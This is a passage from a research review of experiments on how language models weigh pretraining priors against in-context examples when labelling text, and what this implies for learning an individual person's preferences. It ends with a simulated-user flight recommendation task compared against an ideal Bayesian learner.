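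They used 16 classification data sets covering sentiment, toxic language, topic, stance, and whether one sentence follows from or paraphrases another. They tested four sizes of GPT-3 (350 million to 175 billion parameters), Meta's LLaMA (7 to 65 billion) and Meta's older OPT (350 million to 66 billion). Prompts contained up to 32 examples.

With random labels, accuracy hardly changed with the size of the model or the number of examples. The smallest GPT-3 already beat guessing by about 10 points with eight examples. With abstract labels, small models mostly did worse than with random ones, and more examples barely helped. Large models improved steeply as examples were added, and with 32 examples the largest ones did better with abstract labels than with random ones. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 examples to do as well with abstract labels as with correct ones, though LLaMA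 65B fell short. Models also learned more slowly on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

This largely explains the result of Min and colleagues, who worked mostly with models of up to 13 billion parameters and 16 examples. The difference between random and correct labels is small in that range and grows with larger models and longer prompts.

The abstract condition is a less demanding test of preference learning than its name suggests. The model has to discover that "0" stands for a positive review, but it already knows what makes a review positive. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that models may be connecting the new symbols to concepts from training, which would make this kind of learning an advanced form of recognition. A model could therefore pass the test without being able to learn a distinction that nobody has drawn before.

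### Flipped labels

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) used examples that contradicted the model's prior. On six tasks, they reversed a growing share of the labels, until every positive review was labelled "negative" and every negative review "positive". Each prompt had 16 examples per label. They scored the answers against the original labels, so a model that adopted the reversed rule would score far below 50%.

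Small models hardly changed their answers. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, one of the strongest models tested, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, where a perfect reversal would have given 9.7%. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but its instruction-tuned versions never fell below chance. These versions were nevertheless better than the originals at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar". Instruction tuning seems to have helped PaLM learn from examples that didn't conflict with its prior, while making that prior harder to override. Not every post-training method can have this effect on the prior, since text-davinci-002 had also been post-trained and still reversed most of its answers.

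Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, disagreed with both Min and Wei. They objected that Min and colleagues had looked only at whether the top answer was right, had stopped at 16 examples and had tested only one model above 20 billion parameters. Kossen and colleagues tested LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models with up to 70 billion parameters on nine tasks, measuring the probability each model gave to the correct label after every number of examples that fitted in the prompt. Where correctly labelled examples helped, random labels almost always lowered this probability, and for LLaMA-2 70B they did so on every task.

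They also built a task that no model could have seen in training. Two of the researchers supplied private messages they had sent each other, and the models had to identify who wrote each one. All but one of the models did better than guessing, and the LLaMA-2 models improved as they saw more messages. Of these early experiments, this is the closest to learning an idiosyncratic preference, because the answers depended on the habits of two particular people. But unlike with an unusual preference, the models had no reason to expect the opposite answer.

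When Kossen and colleagues flipped the labels, the models learned to predict the flipped labels better than chance but remained less certain of them than of ordinary labels, and more examples eventually stopped narrowing the gap. The models learned neutral labels such as "A" and "B" more slowly than ordinary labels but faster than flipped ones. Telling the model in words that the labels were flipped helped at first, but not once it had seen many examples. Kossen and colleagues conclude that what a model learned in pretraining has "a lasting effect that cannot be surmounted by in-context observations".

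Part of the disagreement with Wei and colleagues is about what to measure. An accuracy score counts a label as flipped once its probability passes 50%, so a model that is 55% sure scores the same as one that is 95% sure. Someone eliciting preferences needs to tell these apart, because at 55% it is usually worth asking another question.

The word "cannot" is too strong for the evidence, though. The prompts used in 2023 were short, and a curve that flattens gradually can look like a permanent plateau in a short prompt. Bigelow and colleagues fitted their formula to flipped labels in financial news, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with behaviour, although flipping the labels took substantially more examples than adopting a persona.

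In another test, Kossen and colleagues showed models equal numbers of examples with ordinary and flipped labels, in different orders. The models' predictions favoured whichever labelling rule came last. A viewer's latest answers could therefore count for more than her earlier ones even if her taste has not changed.

A 2024 follow-up, *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, confirmed that flipped labels affect larger models more, both with and without post-training. But larger models can also be less affected by a wrong label. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, included the test question among six examples and gave it a wrong answer. On familiar tasks, smaller models tended to repeat the wrong answer, while larger ones, of up to 40 billion parameters, tended to answer from prior knowledge. The results are compatible, because every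 example in the flipped-label tests supported the same new rule, whereas here one example contradicted a rule the model had already learned, so it was sensible to ignore it. With preferences, however, a single odd answer may be the only sign that a person makes an exception.

### Competition during pretraining

If recognition and learning are separate abilities, training might strengthen one at the expense of the other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, looked for this in copies of models saved at different points in pretraining. They used Pythia models in six sizes up to 12 billion parameters and five other models with up to 7 billion. At each point they measured recognition with random labels and learning with abstract ones. They counted an interval between copies as competitive if one score rose and the other fell, each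 by more than one percentage point. They defined the intensity of the competition as the size of the fall relative to the rise.

Competitive intervals made up 37.5% of the total for Pythia 6.9B and 56% for MiniCPM 2B. Models with more intense competition tended to do worse with ordinary examples at the end of training (correlation −0.59). Within the Pythia family, competition mostly became less intense as model size increased.

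This is suggestive, but two independent scores would also move in opposite directions about half the time, so the frequency alone does not show that one ability suppresses the other. The correlation comes from only a handful of models, which differ in many ways besides competition.

Wang and colleagues also combined the predictions of two saved copies of Pythia 1B, the one best at recognition and the one best at learning. The pair scored 56.3%, against 44.6% for the ordinary model and 51.7% for Pythia 12B. Two copies chosen at random scored 52.7%, so most of the improvement over the ordinary model came simply from combining two copies, and about a third came from choosing copies with complementary strengths.

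### Newer evidence

All of this work is now history as far as the abilities of leading models are concerned, but the distinction has lasted. Lee (2025), in *Prior Forgetting and In-Context Overfitting*, derived how the two abilities develop in a very simple transformer. Its tasks are lists of hidden weights, as in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, but the lists cluster around a common centre μ that represents shared prior knowledge. The transformer has just two adjustable numbers, and its estimate of the weights is

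ŵ ∝ αμ + κw

where w is the list of weights behind the examples. The number α is the strength of the prior, and κ is the strength of the examples. Early in training both grow. Later κ continues to grow while α shrinks towards zero, which Lee calls prior forgetting. The transformer then trusts its examples too much. If they come from a different task from the question, its error falls at first and then rises again, even though its error on the training objective keeps falling. Lee calls this in-context overfitting, and found the same U-shaped error in a practical transformer.

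So longer pretraining need not entrench a prior, and can even erase it. It is unclear whether this happens in language models. Lee's examples contain no noise, so a learner with enough of them loses little by forgetting what is typical, but people's answers are few and unreliable. The balance between α and κ is also the same for every prompt, whereas a Bayesian would rely on the prior less as examples accumulate.

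A stubborn prior is the subject of Pelusi, Braghin and Trombetta (2026), in *Categorical Prior Lock-in*. They asked two models with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, to invent records that resembled a real table of card transactions, census entries or bank customers. The prompt described the columns and contained up to 100 real records. To compare the invented records with the real table, they used the total variation distance,

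TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|

which is 0 if each value is equally common in both and 1 if they have no values in common. Ten real records were enough to bring the numerical columns much closer to the truth. Columns with many categories, such as occupation or month, improved more slowly, and after 100 records their distance was still at least 0.21. For the columns with 12 to 16 categories it was between 0.21 and 0.58, while simply copying the frequencies in 100 random records would have given about 0.12 to 0.14.

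Only 0.58% of the real card transactions were fraudulent, and the prompt included this figure, so a faithful set of 10,000 invented records should contain about 58 frauds. Neither model produced any frauds in any run, regardless of the number of examples. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 on a tenth of the table raised the average to about 9, and using half the table raised it to 15. If a model simulated a population's opinions in the same way, a view held by one person in 170 would disappear even though the prompt included its exact share.

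Pelusi and colleagues interpret the pattern as the influence of pretraining, but they did not measure the model's prior separately. The prompt gave summary statistics for the numerical columns but no frequencies for most of the categories, which may explain some of the difference. The columns with poor results also had the most categories, which could be the cause. Fine-tuning also used between 1,116 and 648,338 records instead of 100.

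Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same data. When Gemma 2 27B could only read the examples in its prompt, it scored 64.6% on 23 reasoning tasks with up to 30 examples available and 64.2% with about 150. When it was fine-tuned on the same examples, its score rose from 62.6% to 72.6%. In this experiment, at least, the model did not make full use of the examples when they were only in its prompt.

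*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on flipped labels, giving them up to eight examples. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct labelled 92.5% of film reviews correctly after eight ordinary examples and 47.4% after eight flipped ones. The paper reports that the models' "semantic override rate" was exactly zero, but the rate is zero by definition, because it counts an answer only if it matches both the true label and the flipped label. After eight flipped examples, 52.6% of Llama's answers followed the flipped rule, so the examples had cancelled its prior without replacing it.

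By Bayes' rule, eight examples should have been enough. Llama was right about 90% of the time without examples, so a flipped label is about nine times as probable under the reversed rule as under the ordinary one. Eight flipped labels multiply the odds in favour of the reversed rule by 9⁸, or about 43 million, which would overcome a prior of one in a million. The model's limited response would make sense only if its prior made careless labelling far more likely than deliberate reversal. In contrast, *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models of about 1.3 billion parameters learned flipped labels on tasks such as hate speech detection. However, it measures improvement as examples accumulate, and a model can improve considerably without fully adopting the new rule.

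*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) describes the opposite failure, in which examples override the model's priors too easily. Liu gave six base models (models without post-training), with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, eight descriptions of animals, all labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. The models chose "dog" over "cat" at most 12% of the time, compared with 51 to 86% when the examples had both labels. Qwen3 8B chose "dog" 42% of the time when seven of the eight labels were "cat", and 0% when all eight were. When the labels were a mixture of nonsense words, four models gave "dog" a probability below 0.2% and put 42 to 67% on the nonsense words.

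Liu considers this inconsistent with the Bayesian account of Xie and colleagues. That seems too strong, since eight nonsense labels in a row are good evidence that the ninth will be nonsense too. But the result shows how a test of whether a model adapts to a person can mislead. If the descriptions that reveal the ending are always option A, a model may continue with A without having learned anything about the viewer's taste, and this would look like rapid learning. The test therefore has to vary the order of the options, and the examples should include both A and B as answers.

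The two abilities also appear to use different parts of a model. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) examined attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to the current one, in models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. Some heads mainly push the model towards the set of possible labels, while others shift it towards the right label within that set. The two groups overlap little, and disabling heads can damage one ability more than the other. A model could therefore be good at recognising what kind of question it is being asked but poor at learning one person's answers to it.

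### Two users with four judgments each

A model can serve a minority preference by recognising it, but it has to learn an idiosyncratic one from the person's answers. These experiments therefore suggest that a few answers will help people with minority preferences much more than people with idiosyncratic ones. The difference should shrink as people give more answers, and it should be smaller in models that are better at task learning. The prediction would be wrong if both groups gained equally from the same small number of answers.

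For example, Ana wants every film description to include the ending, and Ben wants the ending included only for films longer than two hours. Each is asked directly about two long films and two short ones. Ana says yes to all four, and Ben says yes only to the long ones. Suppose people answer according to their own rule 90% of the time.

One model allows only two patterns: 95% of people never want endings and 5% always do. Each of Ana's answers multiplies the odds that she belongs to the 5% by nine, so after four answers the model puts the probability that she does above 99%. Ben's two yeses also multiply his odds by nine each, but his two noes divide them by nine each, so the odds return to where they started. Although he has followed his own rule perfectly, the model still gives a 95% probability that he never wants endings and that his two yeses were mistakes.

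Another model starts with nearly the same beliefs but assigns a probability of 0.5% each to the rules "long films only" and "short films only", taking this 1% from the probability assigned to people who never want endings. The table shows each model's probability that the answer about the next film is yes. The rows for six answers assume that both users have said yes to two more long films.

| | Ana, any film | Ben, long film | Ben, short film |
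|---|---|---|---|
| No answers, either model | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Four answers, two patterns only | 90% | 14% | 14% |
| Four answers, length rules allowed | 90% | 36% | 13% |
| Six answers, two patterns only | 90% | 75% | 75% |
| Six answers, length rules allowed | 90% | 88% | 19% |

After six answers, the predictions of the model with two patterns have changed a lot, but the change is half wrong. The model now predicts that Ben will want the endings of short films too, although he has refused them both times. A test that covered only long films would count this as successful adaptation.

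The better model succeeds because it gave Ben's rule some probability from the start, so one could say, as Pan and colleagues allow, that it merely recognised a rarer pattern. The difference between recognition and learning is a matter of degree, and depends on how improbable a rule can be at the start and still win after a few answers. If the 1% had to cover rules about twenty features of a film instead of just its length, Ben's rule would start twenty times less probable. Making up for that would take at least one or two more answers as reliable as these, or about five if each answer only doubled the odds.

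### Where the comparison with values breaks down

Sentiment labels have right answers in a way that values may not. If a prompt labels "a wonderful film" as negative, the label is wrong in ordinary English, and a model that still answers "positive" is right about the review even if it has misread the prompt. The viewer who likes to know endings has not made this kind of mistake. Training data also presumably contains far more consistent evidence about what "wonderful" means than about what people want from a film description, so models may resist flipped labels more than they would resist an unusual preference.

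In other ways, sentiment tests are too easy. A flipped label on a clear review is strong evidence, worth a factor of nine in the example above, while one choice between two film descriptions may be worth a factor of two. The reversed rule also relies on a distinction the model already knows well, and Ben's rule may not. The percentages in these experiments therefore don't show how many answers a model needs to learn what someone values.

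Researchers who flip labels also know the rule they have imposed, and it stays the same throughout the prompt. A person may be undecided, or may answer differently once a question makes them think. If Ben refuses the ending of a long film, he may have made a mistake, changed his mind or revealed another part of his rule, and there is no answer key to check which it was.

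## Experiments on judgments of emotion, morality and toxicity

Many text-labeling tasks have no single correct answer either. One reader finds a comment angry, another finds it funny, and both can defend their reading. These tasks test value elicitation more closely than reversed sentiment labels do, because the correct answer depends on whose judgment the model has to predict. The model's prior is also one of the defensible readings, so a model that keeps calling a comment angry may be favoring some readers' judgments over others'.

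Most datasets hide this disagreement. Several annotators, the people who supply the labels, read each text, and the researchers keep the majority's answer.

### How strongly the prior pulls

In *The Strong Pull of Prior Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024) measured the prior's influence on emotion recognition. They used tweets labelled with 11 emotions and Reddit comments from the GoEmotions dataset, whose 27 emotions they pooled into seven groups. A text can have several labels or none. They tested Gemma 7B, OLMo 7B, Llama 2 13B and 70B, and GPT-3.5, and included GPT-4 in a few comparisons.

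To estimate each model's prior, they gave it examples with labels taken at random from other examples, much as Min and colleagues had done. This prompt still shows how common each emotion is and which emotions occur together, so it contains more information than a no-answers baseline. They then gave the model the correct labels and compared its new answers with both the random-label answers and the dataset's labels. One of their measures of similarity between two sets of labels, A and B, is the Jaccard score:

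J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Jaccard similarity is the number of labels in both sets divided by the number in either. If the dataset's labels are anger and disgust and the model answers anger and sadness, the score is 1/3. The prior's pull is positive when a model's answers are closer to its random-label answers than to the dataset's labels.

With 5 to 25 examples, the pull was positive for most models and largest for GPT-3.5, which did hardly any better with correct labels than with random ones. The pull was sometimes negative, but only for smaller models. This seems to contradict the flipped-label experiments, in which larger models adapted more. However, those models had to learn only a single reversal of the sentiment labels, which every example supported. Matching a crowd's judgments of 11 emotions takes many small adjustments, and 25 tweets contain little evidence about each.

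One weakness of the measure is that it compares a model with itself. Two runs share the same blind spots, so they can resemble each other because the model is bad at the task rather than because it discounts the labels. The estimated priors were also unstable, changing with the choice of examples about as much as ordinary predictions did. Chochlakis and colleagues showed that GPT-3.5 could in principle reproduce a labelling scheme, though only one that already matched its priors. They labelled the examples with the answers it had given under random labels, and its score against that scheme was almost double its usual score.

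Demux, a much smaller model trained on these datasets, beat the language models by more than 50% on GoEmotions. So the labels contain a pattern that a model can learn, though Demux learned it from a whole training set rather than 25 examples.

### Whether written reasoning helps

In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, usually after seeing examples that do the same. This might help it apply someone else's standards. *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think* (Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on GoEmotions and on Reddit comments labelled with six moral concerns (care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity). Experts wrote the reasoning for the examples. Six models each labelled 100 comments per dataset: GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 (7B and 70B) and Llama 3 (8B and 70B).

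Reasoning greatly improved the smallest model's emotion labels but did little for the strongest models, and it did not improve the moral labels. The researchers then scrambled the examples, so that neither the reasoning nor the labels belonged to the comments beside them. The larger models' answers to the original prompt were closer to their answers to the scrambled prompt than to the dataset's labels. Even with scrambled examples, GPT-4o mini wrote reasoning that the experts found reasonable for 81% of the moral comments and 89% of the emotional ones, compared with 99% and 95% with the original examples. Plausible reasoning is therefore poor evidence that a model has used the examples.

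Reasoning worked much better in the protein task of Filbry and colleagues, but the prompt in that task stated every rule, whereas here the models had to infer the annotators' standards. More recent kinds of reasoning may not solve this problem. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared 60 set-ups on three tasks. Simple chain-of-thought prompting helped models trained on human feedback to predict disagreement among annotators, but the kind of reasoning that models learn from problems with checkable answers made their predictions worse. However, predicting how a group divides is a different task from predicting the judgment of one member.

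### One person's labels instead of the majority's

Majority labels may cause some of the trouble. Suppose Democrats and Republicans label political posts differently, and each post goes to a few annotators at random. Democrats will be the majority on some posts and Republicans on others, so no single viewpoint explains all the labels, and it is somewhat reasonable for a model to treat the labels as noise.

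Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors*, tested this explanation with the same six models and two datasets. They used labels from 11 annotators, in small groups whose members had labelled the same comments. Every prompt for a group contained the same 45 comments in the same order (15 when the examples included reasoning). Only the labels differed between prompts, and they were either one annotator's or the majority's.

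The majority's labels were harder to predict than most individual annotators' labels, ranking on average at the 22nd percentile for predictability in the prompts without reasoning. The examples also improved predictions of the majority's labels less than average. Showing one person's labels instead therefore helps, but a large gap to trained models like Demux remained, so the use of majority labels does not explain the whole failure.

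Chochlakis and colleagues tested whether an annotator's agreement with the majority correlated with how well the models predicted that annotator and how much the examples helped. Of 24 correlations, 17 were negative, six of them significantly, and only one was significantly positive, so the models tended to do better on annotators who disagreed with the majority. These annotators also tended to be closer to the models' priors.

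This doesn't show that language models favour minorities in general. Each correlation is based on five or six people, with three runs per person counted as separate data points, and the minority is a minority of a small pool of annotators. Distance from the model's prior mattered more than minority status, so a model can find someone in the minority easier to predict than someone in the majority. Annotators far from the prior gained the most from their own examples, partly because they had the most room to improve, but the models still predicted them worst.

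One annotator in this study applied the "authority" label even when a comment merely mentioned an authority figure, which was the closest the study came to an idiosyncratic preference. A model that can learn personal rules should be able to learn this one. The researchers scored the models with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a model finds most of the comments that have a label and seldom applies the label wrongly. With the annotator's own labels in the prompt, F1 for authority rose in 11 of 12 combinations of model and prompt type. When prompted without reasoning, GPT-4o mini's score rose from 0.23 to 0.40. However, F1 also rose in nine of the 12 combinations for "equality", which the researchers chose for comparison because they had seen no clear pattern in it. The average gain was about 0.11 for authority and 0.05 for equality, so the evidence that models learned the rule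 is modest. Even with the annotator's labels, the models were far from applying the rule reliably.

Some personal habits are easier for models to learn from a few labels. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B ten of an annotator's labels. One task was to predict the annotator's rating of how closely two questions paraphrase each other, from −5 to 5. One annotator used 0 much more often than the others, and the models tended to copy this, but they never predicted 0 for two annotators who rarely used it. GPT-4o's average error was 13 to 14% of the scale, compared with 36% for always giving the most frequent rating. When predicting whether an annotator would find a reply ironic, GPT-4o was wrong 29 to 30% of the time, hardly better than the 32% for always giving the most frequent answer, and the other two models did worse than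 that.

In *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, Sorensen and Choi (2025) found a similar contrast with a version of Gemma 3 12B they had trained for these tasks. Cutting an annotator's examples to one raised the error from 12% to 22% of the scale for paraphrases, but only from 28.9% to 30.5% for irony. A model can pick up an annotator's habit of answering 0 from the labels alone, but to learn their sense of irony it has to connect the labels to the replies. After ten answers, a model can therefore appear to have learned a person's judgment well when it has mostly learned how that person uses the scale.

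In *Humans Hallucinate Too*, Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025) used the test comment itself, with its label, as the first example in the prompt, so a model only had to copy the label. On the tweets, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B copied real labels fairly reliably but often did not copy random ones. When the labels were random, the models' answers were closer to the real labels, which were not in the prompt, than to the random labels they were given.

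Chochlakis and colleagues propose using such rejections to find annotators' mistakes. The models accepted individual annotators' labels more often than the majority's, which is encouraging. But on a dataset of reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs, they tended to reproduce annotators' judgments of harm better when the annotators assumed the speaker was outside the community than when they assumed the speaker belonged to it. Such a filter would remove some mistakes, but also some correct answers from the people whose judgments the model reproduces least well.

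### Rescued and corrupted answers

*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) examined how a model's own idea of an annotation task interacts with the kind of written instructions annotators normally follow. Its five main datasets contain comments from social media, online games, a news site and a forum, and each has its own definition of toxic, offensive or hateful language. Some definitions cover only attacks on groups, such as a race or religion, while others include anything rude. Nine models each labelled 1,000 comments per dataset: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5 72B, three versions of Llama (3.1 8B, 3.1 70B and 3.3 70B) and three models from Mistral (Mixtral 8x7B, Mistral Small 24B and Mistral 7B).

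The researchers asked each model to describe in its own words what counts as toxic, for example. They then scored how close this description was in meaning to the dataset's definition, averaging the results from six programs that convert text into lists of numbers. With a sixth toxicity dataset included, there were 54 model-dataset pairs. After they removed the average differences between datasets, the score had a correlation of 0.41 with accuracy (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.62). A model's ability to continue the dataset's comments from memory had no positive correlation with accuracy.

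That accuracy came from prompts that only named the task. When the prompt also included the definition and four labelled examples, the correlation was 0.53. If the supplied definition had fully determined the answers, the model's own concept should not have mattered. But the correlation doesn't prove that the concept was the cause, since a more capable model might be better at both describing and labelling toxicity.

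Casanova and colleagues also tracked individual answers, using two rates:

rescue rate = P(correct with added information | wrong without it)

corruption rate = P(wrong with added information | correct without it)

The rescue rate is the share of initial errors that definitions or examples correct. A second measure is the share of initially correct answers that they make wrong. The overall rescue rate was only 34.8%, ranging from 27.8% for Qwen2.5 72B to 44.2% for Mistral Small 24B. Larger models were not consistently easier to correct.

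This figure pools every kind of added information, including deliberately wrong definitions, so it might understate what correct instructions achieve. In the paper's averages, the correct definition changed 11.3% of labels and raised accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0%. With only two possible labels, every change either corrects an error or creates one, so the definition corrected about 6.5% of all answers and introduced errors in about 4.8%. That gives a rescue rate of 33% and a corruption rate of 6%. The correct definition was therefore no better at fixing errors than the pooled figure suggests. New errors cancelled about three quarters of its benefit because there were four times as many correct answers as wrong ones to begin with.

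Confident errors were the most persistent. The models reported their confidence with each answer, and the rescue rate fell from 51.8% for errors made with 60 to 70% confidence to 20.8% for those above 90%. This drop would follow from Bayes' rule if the confidence were justified. Contrary evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5 overturns a 65% belief, whose odds are about 2 to 1, but reduces a 95% belief only to 79%. But the models were overconfident, so the drop looks more like the result of the overconfident prior described earlier than a failure to use evidence.

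Correcting a model in conversation worked even less well. For six of the models, Casanova and colleagues took a sample of errors and added examples, then the definition, then a request to reconsider, showing the model its earlier answers each time. Together, these steps corrected 18.7% of the errors, and 8.5% of those made with more than 90% confidence. Having its earlier answers in the conversation may have made a model more likely to repeat them. If so, it would be better to give a model a person's judgments before its first answer.

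An uncorrected error is not always an override, because some of the dataset's labels are presumably mistakes that no definition should make a model reproduce. A high rescue rate is also not enough by itself, because a model that answered by coin flip after reading the definition would rescue half of its errors and corrupt half of its correct answers. Researchers therefore need to consider both the rescue rate and the corruption rate, including when they apply them to one person's answers.

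### When the definition is wrong

The same study contains strong evidence that models do respond to definitions. The researchers replaced each dataset's definition with definitions of related concepts. Narrow definitions of hate speech made the models label too few comments as toxic, by 7 to 12 percentage points, and broad definitions of toxicity made them label too many, by 9 to 13 points. A broad definition from online gaming, which came from none of the five datasets, lowered average accuracy to 76.4%. By the same calculation as before, it corrected about 24% of errors and made about 11% of correct answers wrong.

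Reported confidence hardly changed, averaging 87.0% when the prompt only named the task and between 85.0% and 90.6% with the wrong definitions. Casanova and colleagues call this a calibration failure, but they also say that a model may not know that a definition is wrong, and that its confidence may only describe how well an answer fits the instructions. High confidence would then be reasonable, but it still couldn't be used to detect a misunderstanding, because a model that has misread what someone wants can be as confident as one that has understood.

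The paper also reports that one wrong definition, that of hate speech in Fox News comments, averaged 82.6%, slightly better than the 82.0% for the correct definitions. The comparison is unfair because the 82.6% average leaves out the Fox News comments themselves, which were among the hardest to label.

### Stated rules compared with examples

A person can convey what they want to a model by describing it or by giving examples. Casanova and colleagues tested both methods, and added two datasets on which models had to recognise irony or distinguish opinions from facts. The table gives the nine models' average accuracy.

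| Information in the prompt | Toxicity | Irony and opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the task | 80.3% | 65.1% |
| Definition | 82.0% | 68.5% |
| Four examples | 81.5% | 78.8% |
| Definition and four examples | 81.6% | not reported |

On toxicity, the definition did about as well as the examples, and using both was no better. On irony and opinion, four examples helped far more than the definition, which lowered the accuracy of three models. Part of this difference may be because the models learned from the examples how often to use a label as much as when to use it. The examples always included equal numbers of each label. This matched the irony and opinion datasets, where about half the texts have each label, but not the toxicity datasets, where most comments are harmless.

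One stated rule can replace many examples. If Ben said that he wants endings only for films longer than two hours, a model that had missed his rule after four answers would probably apply it at once. This works because "two hours" means the same to everyone. If he asked for endings "unless the film is clever", the model would have to use its own idea of cleverness, and a few examples would show where his differs.

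Models can also rely on a concept's name instead of its definition. *Codebook LLMs* (2024), a study of concepts from political science, gave each label another label's definition in the instructions. A model that followed the definitions would have done as well as before, but the models did worse, as they also did when the labels were meaningless. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) points out that ordinary accuracy cannot separate these influences when the name, the definition and the examples all support the same answer, so it changes the definitions and the examples independently. In value elicitation, telling whether a model is using a person's stated rule or their choices would likewise require questions on which the two disagree. They sometimes do, as with the participant in the study by Li and colleagues who broke their own rule about email addresses, and it isn't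 obvious that a model should then follow the rule.

### A definition is not a person's value

A dataset's definition is a policy that researchers wrote and annotators interpreted, so a model that labels a comment contrary to it may not have overridden anyone's preference. The rescue rates from this study therefore don't show how often a model would override a person. Developers may also deliberately train models to be cautious about toxicity, and Casanova and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate such caution from an inability to adapt. A model might be more flexible on subjects where it wasn't trained to be cautious, such as film endings.

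The studies of individual annotators come closer to measuring personal preferences because each label is tied to a particular person, but the labels record how that person classifies a text, not what they want. Someone may call a joke rude and enjoy it, so a model could predict all of their labels correctly and still choose the wrong jokes for them.

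## Experiments with simulated users whose preferences are known

To check whether a model has learned what someone wants, an experimenter has to know what that person wants, which is rarely certain with real people. It is certain with a simulated user, a short program that has fixed preferences and always chooses according to them. The experimenter can calculate which preferences are consistent with the choices so far, and therefore what an ideal Bayesian would predict after any number of choices. If a model does worse than that, the cause can't be a shortage of evidence or a user who answered carelessly or changed their mind.

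### The flight task

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had language models recommend flights to a simulated user whose preferences the researchers knew. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and recommends one. The user then confirms the choice or names the flight they wanted instead. The prompt states that the user's preferences stay the same but doesn't describe them. After each round, the researchers test the model without feedback on 100 new sets of three flights, where random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

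A user's preferences consist of four weights, θ₁ to θ₄, one for each feature. Each weight is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A negative weight means that the user wants a low value, such as a low price, and zero means that they don't care. If φ₁ to φ₄ are a flight's features, scaled from 0 to 1, its value to the user is

r = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + θ₃φ₃ + θ₄φ₄

and the user picks the flight with the highest r. Five possible values for each of four weights give 625 combinations. Leaving out the user who cares about nothing, there are 624.

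The ideal learner, which Qiu and colleagues call the Bayesian Assistant, starts with all 624 sets of weights equally likely. After each choice, it discards every set that would have led to a different choice and rescales the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1. It then averages the remaining weights and recommends the flight with the highest value under that average.

A smaller version, with invented numbers, can be worked by hand. Suppose that only price and duration matter and that there are four possible users, each with a prior of 25%. On the scale from 0 to 1, the flights are:

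| | Price, round 1 | Duration, round 1 | Price, round 2 | Duration, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Flight 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Flight 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The user picks flight 1 in the first round and flight 2 in the second.

| Possible user (price weight, duration weight) | Prior | Would pick in round 1 | After round 1 | Would pick in round 2 | After round 2 |
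|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a low price (−1, 0) | 25% | Flight 1 | 50% | Flight 1 | 0% |
| Wants a short flight (0, −1) | 25% | Flight 3 | 0% | Flight 1 | 0% |
| Wants both (−1, −1) | 25% | Flight 2 | 0% | Flight 1 | 0% |
| Wants a long flight (0, 1) | 25% | Flight 1 | 50% | Flight 2 | 100% |

After the first round, the user could still want either a low price or a long flight, perhaps to sleep on it. The average weights are −0.5 for price and 0.5 for duration. In the second round, these weights give flight 2 a value of 0.15, against 0.05 for flight 1 and 0 for flight 3, so the ideal learner recommends flight 2. The user's choice of that flight then shows whether they want low prices or long flights.

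Because simulated users never make mistakes, one choice can rule out a preference completely, however probable it was. Even if the prior for wanting a long flight were 1% and the other three types had 33% each, the ideal learner would be certain of the user's type after the second round. An unchanged prediction can be reasonable when the prior is strong and the evidence is weak, but that explanation applies much less here than it did to the film viewer.

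However, the model isn't told that the user never makes mistakes. Suppose a model starts from the same 1% and expects one choice in ten to be a mistake, equally likely to land on either of the other flights. It would assign the long-flight user a probability of 33% after two rounds, and 90% after one more choice that none of the other users would make. Some of a model's shortfall could therefore be reasonable caution, although five rounds should overcome most of that caution.

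### How untuned models did

Qiu and colleagues tested eight models as released. They also had 720 people play the assistant for 48 of the simulated users.

| | Accuracy after round 1 | Accuracy after round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
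| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

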